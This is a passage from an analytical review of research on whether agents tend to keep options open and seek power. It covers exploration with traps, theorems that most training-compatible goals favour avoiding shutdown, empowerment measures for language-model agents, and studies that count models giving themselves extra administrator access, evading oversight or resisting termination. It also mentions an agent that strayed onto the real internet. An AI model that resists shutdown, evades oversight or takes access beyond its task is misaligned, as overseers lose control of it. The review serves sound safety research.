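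The formula has the same form as POWER. If each possible goal counts as a taste and the weights follow the distribution of goals, the value of the menu of R1 and R2 equals J's POWER, and the value of the menu containing only L equals L's POWER. But Kreps's condition on menus doesn't imply that an agent will go right at the fork, because it only compares a menu with its own parts, and L isn't on the menu at J. An agent can satisfy the condition and still go left if L does well under most of the tastes it expects. As before, the preference for going right depends on treating the three outcomes alike.

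### Exploring a world that contains traps

So far the agent has had to choose without resolving its initial doubts, but it can also try things out and correct its model. Much of the theory of reinforcement learning assumes that the environment is ergodic, meaning that the agent can get from any state to any other and so recover from every mistake. This assumption fails for the fork and for any world in which a machine can break.

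*Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* (Cohen, Catt and Hutter, 2020) examines agents that start out unable to rule out any computable environment. It calls an agent strongly asymptotically optimal if, in every such environment, the gap between what the agent achieves and the best it could still achieve from its present position shrinks to zero with probability 1. This demand is weak in one respect, since an agent at the bottom of a pit meets it by doing as well as possible in the pit. The paper also assumes that the real world offers no "heaven", a course of action that brings nearly the maximum reward forever.

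1. Choose any computable course of action and any recognisable situation that keeps recurring. Suppose the agent tries that course in that situation only a limited number of times, say nine.
2. Imagine a second environment that behaves exactly like the real one until the tenth try, after which every reward is the maximum. This environment is computable too.
3. An agent that never makes the tenth try has the same experience in both environments, so nothing it observes can tell them apart.
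4. In the second environment it keeps passing up a near-perfect future, so its shortfall never disappears and it isn't asymptotically optimal there. An agent with the guarantee must therefore make the tenth try, and by the same argument every later one.
5. Suppose some course of action destroys the agent with a probability of at least $\varepsilon$ whenever it tries it in a recurring situation. After $j$ separate tries, its chance of survival is at most $(1-\varepsilon)^j$, which goes to zero.

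So the agent is either destroyed or reaches a point after which it has no recognisable, recurring chance of destroying itself. Cohen and colleagues call the second case incapacity. A chess program that can't destroy itself isn't incapacitated in any ordinary sense, but they argue that a capable agent in the real world could lose access to every means of self-destruction only by losing most of its other abilities. If each try has a probability $\varepsilon=0.001$ of destroying the agent, its chance of surviving a thousand tries is 37 per cent, and its chance of surviving ten thousand is less than one in 20,000. A similar theorem covers agents whose shortfall vanishes only on average over time.

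The theorem is relevant to keeping options open because it applies to any event, not only destruction. Suppose the start of the fork also has a waiting action that lets the agent stay there indefinitely, with a reward of 0.9 per step, while all three final states give a reward of 0.1. An agent with the guarantee will still leave, giving up all its options to find out what they are worth, because otherwise it would have infinitely many chances to try "left" and never take one.

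How much this matters depends on whether anyone needs such a strong guarantee. Hardly anybody would take the second environment in the proof seriously, and the theorem doesn't specify when the disaster happens. But Cohen and colleagues discuss three existing agents that have the guarantee in its strong or average form, and show that these agents end up destroyed or incapacitated even if the real world does contain a heaven. One of them uses Thompson sampling, repeatedly drawing one environment at random from its current beliefs and acting for a while as if that environment were real.

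An agent that maximises expected reward under its beliefs has no such guarantee and may stop exploring. In an example from Cohen and colleagues, action 0 always gives a reward of 1/2. Action 1 gives 0 until some unknown step and 1 from then on, but the agent initially assigns probability 1/2 to action 1 never giving a reward. With a discount factor of 0.9, trying action 1 once at the first step and keeping to it if it gives a reward is worth 0.59, more than the 0.5 from never trying it. If the agent tries action 1 at step 100 and gets nothing, the probability that it will ever give a reward is only 1/103. Another try is then worth at most 0.46, so the agent stops. If action 1 begins to give rewards at step 101, the agent will never find out. Cohen and colleagues think this is reasonable, given what full exploration leads to.

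### Beliefs that rule out exploring

The agent in that example stopped because the evidence was by then against action 1. An agent can also start with beliefs that keep it from ever collecting evidence. Leike and Hutter (2015) proved this in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* for AIXI, a theoretical agent that gives some probability to every computable environment and maximises expected discounted reward.

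They begin with an ordinary set of initial beliefs and any computable policy $\pi$. They then add one more environment, which behaves exactly as the agent would otherwise expect while it follows $\pi$, but pays zero forever once it departs from $\pi$. Giving this environment weight 1 for every weight $\varepsilon$ on the original beliefs produces what they call a dogmatic prior. With rewards between 0 and 1, departing from $\pi$ can be worth at most

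$$\frac{\varepsilon}{1+\varepsilon}.$$

The agent therefore keeps to $\pi$ as long as it expects more than $\varepsilon$ from doing so. Experience can't correct its beliefs, because both sets of beliefs predict the same observations for an agent that follows $\pi$. A gambler with such beliefs can stay forever at any slot machine that pays something, and an agent in a larger world can stay forever in any loop that gives some reward.

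On the fork with $\varepsilon=0.01$, a patient agent goes right for fewer than one goal in a hundred if it has a dogmatic prior in favour of left, and for nearly all goals if the prior favours right. The number of final states has little effect in either case, and the agent never sees the branch its prior disfavours.

Leike and Hutter regard such priors as unnatural, but their results show that the theory of AIXI doesn't exclude them. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) extends the proof to further classes of environments. The problem disappears in ergodic MDPs if the agent becomes ever more patient over time, because it can recover from any mistake and always has enough future left to make exploring worthwhile. It also disappears for an agent that cares only about the next reward in a prediction task, because distant punishment can't deter it.

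The usual remedy is to make the agent explore more than is optimal under its beliefs. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025), for example, suggests adding Thompson sampling. But by Cohen and colleagues' theorem, Thompson sampling is one of the methods that lead to destruction or incapacity. Leike and Hutter also note that one such agent has to take actions it knows are very likely to be extremely harmful or dangerous. In a world with traps, an agent loses its options if it explores without limit, though it may never learn what they are if it explores too little.

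### Exploring only where return is possible

Moldovan and Abbeel (2012), in *Safe Exploration in Markov Decision Processes*, let the agent explore only while it can get home. They give the example of a novice helicopter pilot who stays low enough to land safely by switching off the engine. Suppose someone recalls the agent at a random time $T$, when it is in state $S_T$. Its exploration policy is $\delta$-safe if there is a return policy such that

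$$\Pr(\text{the agent gets from } S_T \text{ back to its starting state})\ge\delta,$$

where the probability takes into account both chance and the agent's uncertainty about the world.

Three simpler definitions of safety fail. A list of safe states is inadequate because a state can be safe to visit once but dangerous to visit repeatedly. Requiring a way back in every model the agent considers possible is also inadequate. If the way back is up in one model and left in another, the agent doesn't know which to take, as with the unmarked exits at J. Requiring a way back in the average of the agent's models fails too. Suppose a door either always opens or never does, with equal probability. In the average model, each push has a half chance of opening it, so an agent that keeps pushing is certain to get through eventually, but in reality half of such agents would be stuck.

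Deciding whether a $\delta$-safe policy exists is NP-hard, so Moldovan and Abbeel use a stricter condition that a computer can check efficiently. They plan with the average model but subtract a penalty at every step for how much the possible models differ on that step. For one push on the door, the average model gives a 0.5 chance of getting through and the penalty is also 0.5, so the agent plans as if the push had no chance of working. If the door were known to open half the time, the models would not differ and there would be no penalty. The method first finds the best way home from every state, then the most informative exploration that satisfies the stricter condition. It handled grids of up to 50 by 100 cells, including a simulated map of Martian terrain. The agent may not explore as well as it safely could, because the stricter condition also excludes some safe policies.

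This rule makes an agent keep options open whatever its goal is, but only those it can reach from home. On the fork with a waiting action, nothing leads back to the start, so an agent that must always be able to return stays there and never uses its three options. If there were a road back from J, the agent could go to J, look at the exits and return. For a patient agent that knows only L's reward at first, the road back would raise the average final reward from 0.72 to 0.75, because the agent would no longer have to give up L to learn the rewards at R1 and R2.

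Cohen and colleagues list robust planning as another existing approach to safe exploration. But a robust planner that distrusts the road to J goes left and gets no data about the road, so it has no reason to distrust it less next time. Moldovan and Abbeel also thought that one well-known robust method could not be used to limit danger while the agent pursues a separate aim of learning. *Safe Exploration in Finite Markov Decision Processes with Gaussian Processes* (2016) starts from a few states that are known to be safe and uses measurements there to predict which neighbouring states are safe. The agent enters new states as the predictions become more certain, but only if it will be able to return. This method takes less computation than Moldovan and Abbeel's but applies only when the result of each action is certain.

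Cohen and colleagues propose an agent, Mentee, that leaves exploration to a mentor. Mentee usually follows its own plan but sometimes lets the mentor choose the action, more often when it expects to learn more from doing so. In the long run it performs at least as well as the mentor and almost never defers. The mentor needn't be skilled, because Mentee can use what it learns to plan better than the mentor does, as it did in a small test world with traps. But the mentor must avoid the traps, and Mentee is guaranteed only to do as well as the mentor. If the mentor never goes near J, Mentee can meet that guarantee without finding out what is there.

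## Trained policies and language-model agents

Most agents in use today do most of their learning before deployment. Training tries out behaviour and adjusts a policy according to the reward, and the resulting policy may do little planning of its own. Training is also a bounded search, so the policy can use an option only if that option or a similar one came up in training.

Suppose a learner practises on the fork, and reaching J takes a series of moves that the learner gets right by random exploration once in 1,000 attempts. Every other attempt ends at L. One visit to J reveals the rewards at R1 and R2, and after its last attempt the learner settles on the best final state it has found.

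| Attempts in training | Chance of having found J | Probability of going right | Arrangements of three rewards that favour right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.10 | 0.06 | 0 of 6 |
| 500 | 0.39 | 0.26 | 0 of 6 |
| 1,000 | 0.63 | 0.42 | 4 of 6 |
| 10,000 | 1.00 | 0.67 | 4 of 6 |

An arrangement favours right if training is more likely to produce a policy that goes right than one that goes left. The number of arrangements that favour right jumps from zero to four at the 693rd attempt, when the learner becomes more likely than not to have found J. At 1,000 attempts most arrangements favour right, although the average learner still goes left.

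### Leaving the first room in Montezuma's Revenge

*Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* examines a similar situation in Montezuma's Revenge, an Atari game in which the player explores a temple and collects keys, swords, torches and amulets. The first room contains a key that the player needs to get out. Turner and Tadepalli treat the whole training method as a decision procedure that takes a reward function and produces a trained policy. The method is retargetable if permuting the rewards before training makes it produce policies that leave the first room instead of policies that stay there.

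The simplest learner they analyse only picks a first move. It has five moves, practises 100 times, and then keeps to the move with the highest reward it has seen. During practice it takes the best-looking move except with probability $\varepsilon$, when it tries one of the other four. If one move has the highest reward, the learner ends up with it with probability at least

$$1-\left(1-\frac{\varepsilon}{4}\right)^{100}.$$

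Turner and Tadepalli use this to prove that in every orbit, at least four times as many reward functions lead the learner to one of the other four moves as to "down". They treat the bound as practically 1 without fixing $\varepsilon$. The bound is 0.92 at $\varepsilon=0.1$ but 0.22 at $\varepsilon=0.01$, so the argument works only if the learner explores enough.

The first moves an agent tends to choose can make survival less likely. If climbing down the ladder were the only first move that didn't kill the player, this learner would still pick one of the four fatal moves for most reward functions over moves. A planner whose reward depends on where it ends up would usually climb down.

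Turner and Tadepalli also fully prove that a perfect planner whose objective depends only on the screen at step 1,000 tends to leave the room. Such a planner needs an exhaustive search, which nobody runs on this game. For learners, Turner and Tadepalli switch to a simpler reward that gives each kind of item a weight and adds up the weights of the items the player holds at the end.

DQN, a 2015 version of Q-learning that stores its values in a neural network, scored zero in the game. Turner and Tadepalli infer that it never picked up the first key. It therefore never received a reward that depended on the weights, so training would have produced the same policy whatever the weights were. That policy stays in the first room under every permutation of the weights, just as no permutation of rewards affects a learner on the fork that has never seen J. The inference is sound for rewards based on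 items, but a reward for each step towards the door might well have got DQN out, so the failure depends on the reward as well as the learner.

They then imagine a learner that can explore three more rooms, one of which contains a sword. If its policy stays in the first room, they argue, the key must have a higher weight than the sword, and swapping the two weights will make it leave to get the sword. This argument is informal, and their own list of possible inventories includes one where a player leaves and finishes with both the sword and the key. When all weights are positive, both items together are worth more than the key alone. A learner that knows these rooms and maximises its reward therefore leaves for every positive weighting, so the case where it stays and the weights need swapping never arises. The tendency to leave is real, but in this example it comes from assuming that more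 items are always better.

In a formal version of the result, for a planner that knows the whole level, at least three times as many weightings in every orbit favour leaving as favour staying. Turner and Tadepalli state this for all real weights, but the end of their proof covers only positive weights. The three-to-one ratio is easiest to see when one weight is positive and the other three are negative. The planner then wants one kind of item and avoids the rest, so it has a reason to stay only if the item it wants is the key, which is true in a quarter of the arrangements.

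Go-Explore, a 2021 method that records how to return to places it has reached and explores onward from them, can solve the game. Turner and Tadepalli expect it to be far more retargetable than DQN. They speculate from cases like these that more capable training methods are more retargetable, and that sufficiently advanced ones will tend to produce agents that seek power.

The fork supports the first part of this up to a point. With more practice, the number of arrangements that favour going right rises from none to four, then stays there. But in this example, greater capability only means finding more outcomes, and the learner has no default behaviour. An example in the paper's appendix shows why default behaviour matters. If all the item weights are zero, permuting them changes nothing, so the learner's default behaviour determines whether it leaves, and learners in this game tend to stay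 where they are.

### Goals that fit the training record

In *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents*, Krakovna and Kramar (2023) consider what goal an agent might have after training. They assume that the agent learns a goal, which they represent as a reward function that may differ from the one its designers used. The training-compatible goal set contains every reward function under which the agent's actions in the states it visited during training were the best available. Their example is CoinRun, a game in which the coin was always at the end of the level during training. The agent's actions during training were therefore consistent with both "reach the coin" and "reach the end". When researchers moved the coin, the agent ignored it and ran to the end.

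Krakovna and Kramar consider what happens when the agent faces a new situation in which one action shuts it down and the others don't. They assume that all rewards are zero or positive, that the shutdown state did not occur in training, and that the agent can no longer reach any state that occurred in training.

1. Pick a state that the agent could reach and keep returning to. If the agent is patient enough, its discounted number of visits there is greater than 1. It can visit the shutdown state only once.
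2. Suppose that shutting down is best under some compatible goal. The shutdown state must then have a higher reward than the other state, since one visit to it is worth at least as much as repeated visits to the other.
3. Exchange the two rewards. The other state now has the higher reward and pays it more than once, so shutting down is no longer best.
4. The exchange affects only states that the agent never visited in training, so the new goal is also compatible with training.
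5. If there are $n$ states like the one in step 1, each gives a different exchange. At least $n/(n+1)$ of the compatible goals therefore favour avoiding shutdown.

Step 4 holds if the agent could not have reached the new states during training, as when it starts in a new level. It can fail if an action the agent passed up in training would have led to one of them. A new goal that gives that state a high reward could make the passed-up action the better choice, and the goal would then not fit what the agent did in training.

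The result also depends on how the model represents shutdown. Suppose L is the shutdown state and gives its reward only once, while R1 and R2 give theirs at every step. L can be exchanged with either R1 or R2, so the theorem guarantees that at least two-thirds of goals favour going right. With uniformly distributed rewards and $\gamma=0.9$, the actual share is 99.9 per cent. In the original fork, where L also gives its reward at every step, it is 65 per cent.

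The assumption that training selects a goal at random from the compatible set seems the hardest to defend. It implies that what the agent learned about the states it visited has no influence on its preferences among new ones. But the CoinRun agent pursued the same simple aim in old and new levels. Similarly, an agent that has learned to accept shutdown in a thousand situations might accept it in the next one. The theorem can't represent this, because it treats the new shutdown state as unrelated to the old ones.

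Krakovna and Kramar list their assumptions and hope that others will relax them. They still assume perfect planning, since their agent pursues its learned goal optimally.

### Reward as an input to training

Turner and colleagues expected later work to extend their theory to learned policies, but Turner came to doubt that it could be extended directly. He argued in a 2022 essay, summarised in a footnote in *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power*, that reward changes a network during training and so affects how it behaves elsewhere, but doesn't ensure that the network will try to obtain reward in new situations.

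Suppose R1 has the highest reward on the fork and training produces a policy that goes right. The policy may have learned to seek R1, to seek whichever outcome has the highest reward, or just to turn right. If someone swaps the rewards of L and R1 after training, only a policy that seeks the highest reward will switch to the left. Theorems about optimal policies for a reward function describe this kind of agent.

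This objection doesn't affect the retargetability theorem, which doesn't require reward to be the agent's goal. If exchanging the rewards before training redirects the resulting policy, the theorem applies to the training process, even if all the policy learns is which way to turn. The 2021 theorems also hold for an agent that plans perfectly towards some internal goal, with that goal in place of the reward. Keeping options open is optimal for most reward functions, but concluding that agents trained on most reward functions will do it also requires evidence about what training produces.

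### Measuring a language model's influence

A language-model agent acts by writing text, such as commands, web clicks or calls to other software. Song, Gore and Kleiman-Weiner (2025) measured how much such agents affect what happens next in *Estimating the Empowerment of Language Model Agents*. They use effective empowerment, which is the information that an agent's action carries about a later state, averaged over the states the agent visits. They calculate it under the agent's own policy instead of taking the maximum over all ways of acting.

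Effective empowerment doesn't measure a preference for options. On the fork, with the final state as the later state, a perfect planner with random goals scores 0.92 bits at the start, an agent that chooses by coin toss scores 1 bit, and an agent that goes right for every goal scores 0.

Song and colleagues estimated the quantity from text by training networks to distinguish the observations that followed an action from random ones. In small puzzles where they could also calculate the quantity directly, the rank correlation between the two methods was 0.80 to 0.94. They then changed the agent while keeping the puzzle fixed, using a four-by-four grid with six movable boxes and the Tower of Hanoi with four discs.

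Removing the instruction to reason in writing before acting reduced effective empowerment from 0.19 to 0.01 bits on the grid and from 0.29 to 0.09 bits in the Tower of Hanoi. Letting the agent see its previous three responses raised effective empowerment from about 0.3 to 0.4 bits in the Tower of Hanoi. Task rewards moved in the same direction. These comparisons vary planning effort and memory directly, and the results fit the idea that an agent with less of either can use fewer of its available options.

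Song and colleagues also made the puzzles harder, increasing the number of boxes from four to seven and the number of discs from three to five. Effective empowerment fell relative to the theoretical maximum. The gap between the two is similar to the gap between suboptimal POWER and POWER.

The measure was less reliable on realistic tasks. The tests on WebArena, a set of simulated websites, covered GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini, o3 and Qwen2.5-32B, all of which newer models have since overtaken. Higher empowerment went with higher reward on three of the four kinds of site, with rank correlations of 0.83 to 0.94, but not on the shopping site. For the pooled results, the correlation was only 0.39. Qwen had high empowerment on the forum site partly because 40 per cent of its runs left the simulated site for the real internet, where it reached many different pages without completing its task.

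They also tested three sizes of Qwen2.5 as customer-service agents. In an airline task, empowerment rose with size, from 0.59 to 0.71 to 0.74. In a retail task, where all three models failed more than 90% of the time, empowerment fell with size. The smaller models made up invalid commands, which produced many different error messages, and the method counted this variety as influence.

One of their experiments does involve hidden options. An agent had to find a username and password on a hidden page and type them in before it could use an online shop's administration panel. GPT-4o with a memory of one step did this in 137 of 182 runs. GPT-4o without memory and GPT-4o-mini never did. Typing valid credentials scored 0.27 bits on average, compared with −0.09 for invalid ones, a negative value that comes from the approximation. Memory matters here for the same reason as it does at the fork with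 a sign at the start. But the task required the agent to log in, so these runs don't test whether it would seek access for its own purposes.

### Planners that test their own model

Fang and Ke (2025), in *Information Seeking for Robust Decision Making under Partial Observability*, varied hidden state and model error more directly. Each of their text-based tasks has a basic version and at least one altered version, in which a robot arm misses every target by a constant offset, a mobile robot's controls are reversed, paint tubes are mislabeled, or the agent doesn't know at the start which block it is holding.

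They compared their own method, InfoSeeker, with four existing ways of planning with language models. InfoSeeker prompts the model to run small tests of its assumptions before it makes or revises a plan. The table gives the percentage of altered tasks completed within 100 steps, and "Best other" is the highest score among the four existing methods.

| Altered task | Gemini 2.0 Flash, best other | Gemini 2.0 Flash, InfoSeeker | GPT-4o, best other | GPT-4o, InfoSeeker |
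|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robot arm with an offset | 6 | 80 | 12 | 22 |
| Robot with reversed controls | 18 | 46 | 8 | 44 |
| Paint with wrong labels | 6 | 14 | 10 | 36 |
| Paint in a dirty container | 60 | 80 | 76 | 78 |
| One stack, unknown block in hand | 22 | 62 | 20 | 34 |
| Several stacks, unknown block in hand | 36 | 34 | 50 | 26 |

The same existing methods often did well on the basic versions. One completed every basic robot-arm task with both models, but once the arm had an offset, it completed only 6 per cent with one model and 12 per cent with the other. It received feedback after each action but kept planning as if its commands worked as described.

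The paper's headline gain of 74 percentage points comes from the robot-arm task with Gemini. The gain on the same task with GPT-4o was 10 points, and InfoSeeker did worse than the best existing method when the agent had to build several stacks. Fang and Ke's case for testing assumptions is strong when a single wrong belief ruins every plan, but weaker when the task also needs a long, careful sequence of moves.

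Reversed controls would also reverse the tendency on the fork. A patient planner that doesn't notice the reversal ends up on the right only when it tries to go left, which happens for one goal in three. If it can try the controls once before the fork, the probability of ending up on the right returns to 2/3. Fang and Ke measured only task success, so we can't tell from their experiments whether language models with a better picture of the world also keep more options open.

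### Looking for power-seeking directly

In *SysAdmin*, Azarm, Wei and Nambiar (2026) had seven frontier models administer a sandboxed Linux computer. Each run consisted of ten tasks in one conversation, such as fixing a service or creating a user account. The researchers chose tasks that a model could complete without extra access, but for which it would be useful. A model asked to create a read-only account might, for example, also give itself permanent administrator rights.

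Azarm and colleagues counted behaviour as power-seeking if the model acquired resources, evaded oversight or resisted termination beyond what the task needed. They used other language models to judge the logs, and corrected the judges' errors using human labels. Over 2,800 tasks, the corrected rate ranged from 0 to about 5 per cent across models. The judges caught every case in which the researchers had explicitly prompted a model to seek power, so they can at least recognise obvious examples.

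The four test conditions varied incentives but did not vary planning budget, observability or model quality. Some prompts warned the model that it would face termination if it passed fewer than 70 per cent of its tests, and some warned that reviewers would look for shortcuts. The experiment therefore measures how often the behaviour occurs under these pressures.

The low rates of power-seeking that Azarm and colleagues found don't conflict with the theorems, which count over many goals, while each administrator had one assigned task that it could finish without extra power. The rates also fit Tarsney's view that convergence is most predictive when an agent has a chance of near-absolute power, which no sandboxed administrator has. They also depend on how power-seeking is defined. Azarm and colleagues found that resistance to having goals changed was more pronounced, but they classified it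 separately, although preserving one's current aims is a standard example of instrumental convergence.

In *Questioning Instrumental Convergence in RLVR*, Alparslan, Tanwisuth and Petterson (2026) tested 16 versions of OLMo-3-7B-Think saved at different points in training. They gave each version 76 prompts about behaviour such as evading shutdown, making copies of oneself and deceiving people, and GPT-4o judged whether each response expressed reasoning of that kind. Training used example answers first, then pairs of better and worse answers, and finally reinforcement learning with automatically checked rewards on tasks such as mathematics and coding.

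| Stage of training | Responses with instrumental reasoning |
|---|---|
| After example answers | 25.0% |
| After answer pairs | 38.2% |
| Reinforcement learning, step 200 | 46.1% |
| Reinforcement learning, step 800 | 22.4% |
| Final model | 11.8% |

More than half of the rise came before reinforcement learning began. The peak at step 200 is uncertain, because it is only six prompts above the previous stage and a second judge agreed with GPT-4o on only 55 per cent of the responses at that step. The overall decline has better support. Between the first stage and the final model, 13 prompts changed from instrumental to not instrumental and 3 changed the other way. A split at least this uneven would occur about 2 per cent of the time if both directions were equally likely. A preliminary test of a larger, 32-billion-parameter version also showed a decline, from 35.5 to 22.4 per cent.

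Alparslan and colleagues cut responses off at 1,024 tokens (short pieces of text). If a model learns to reason at length, a later version might run out of space before reaching the part that a judge would count. They also scored what the model wrote, not what it did when it had real options.

Later reinforcement learning was thus associated with less instrumental reasoning in this model, which doesn't fit the simple account that more training brings more power-seeking. But this result doesn't test the speculation about retargetability, because all 16 versions come from the same training process with the same rewards. Testing that would require training one base model many times, with rewards permuted among the outcomes it could reach, and counting how many of the resulting policies kept their options open.
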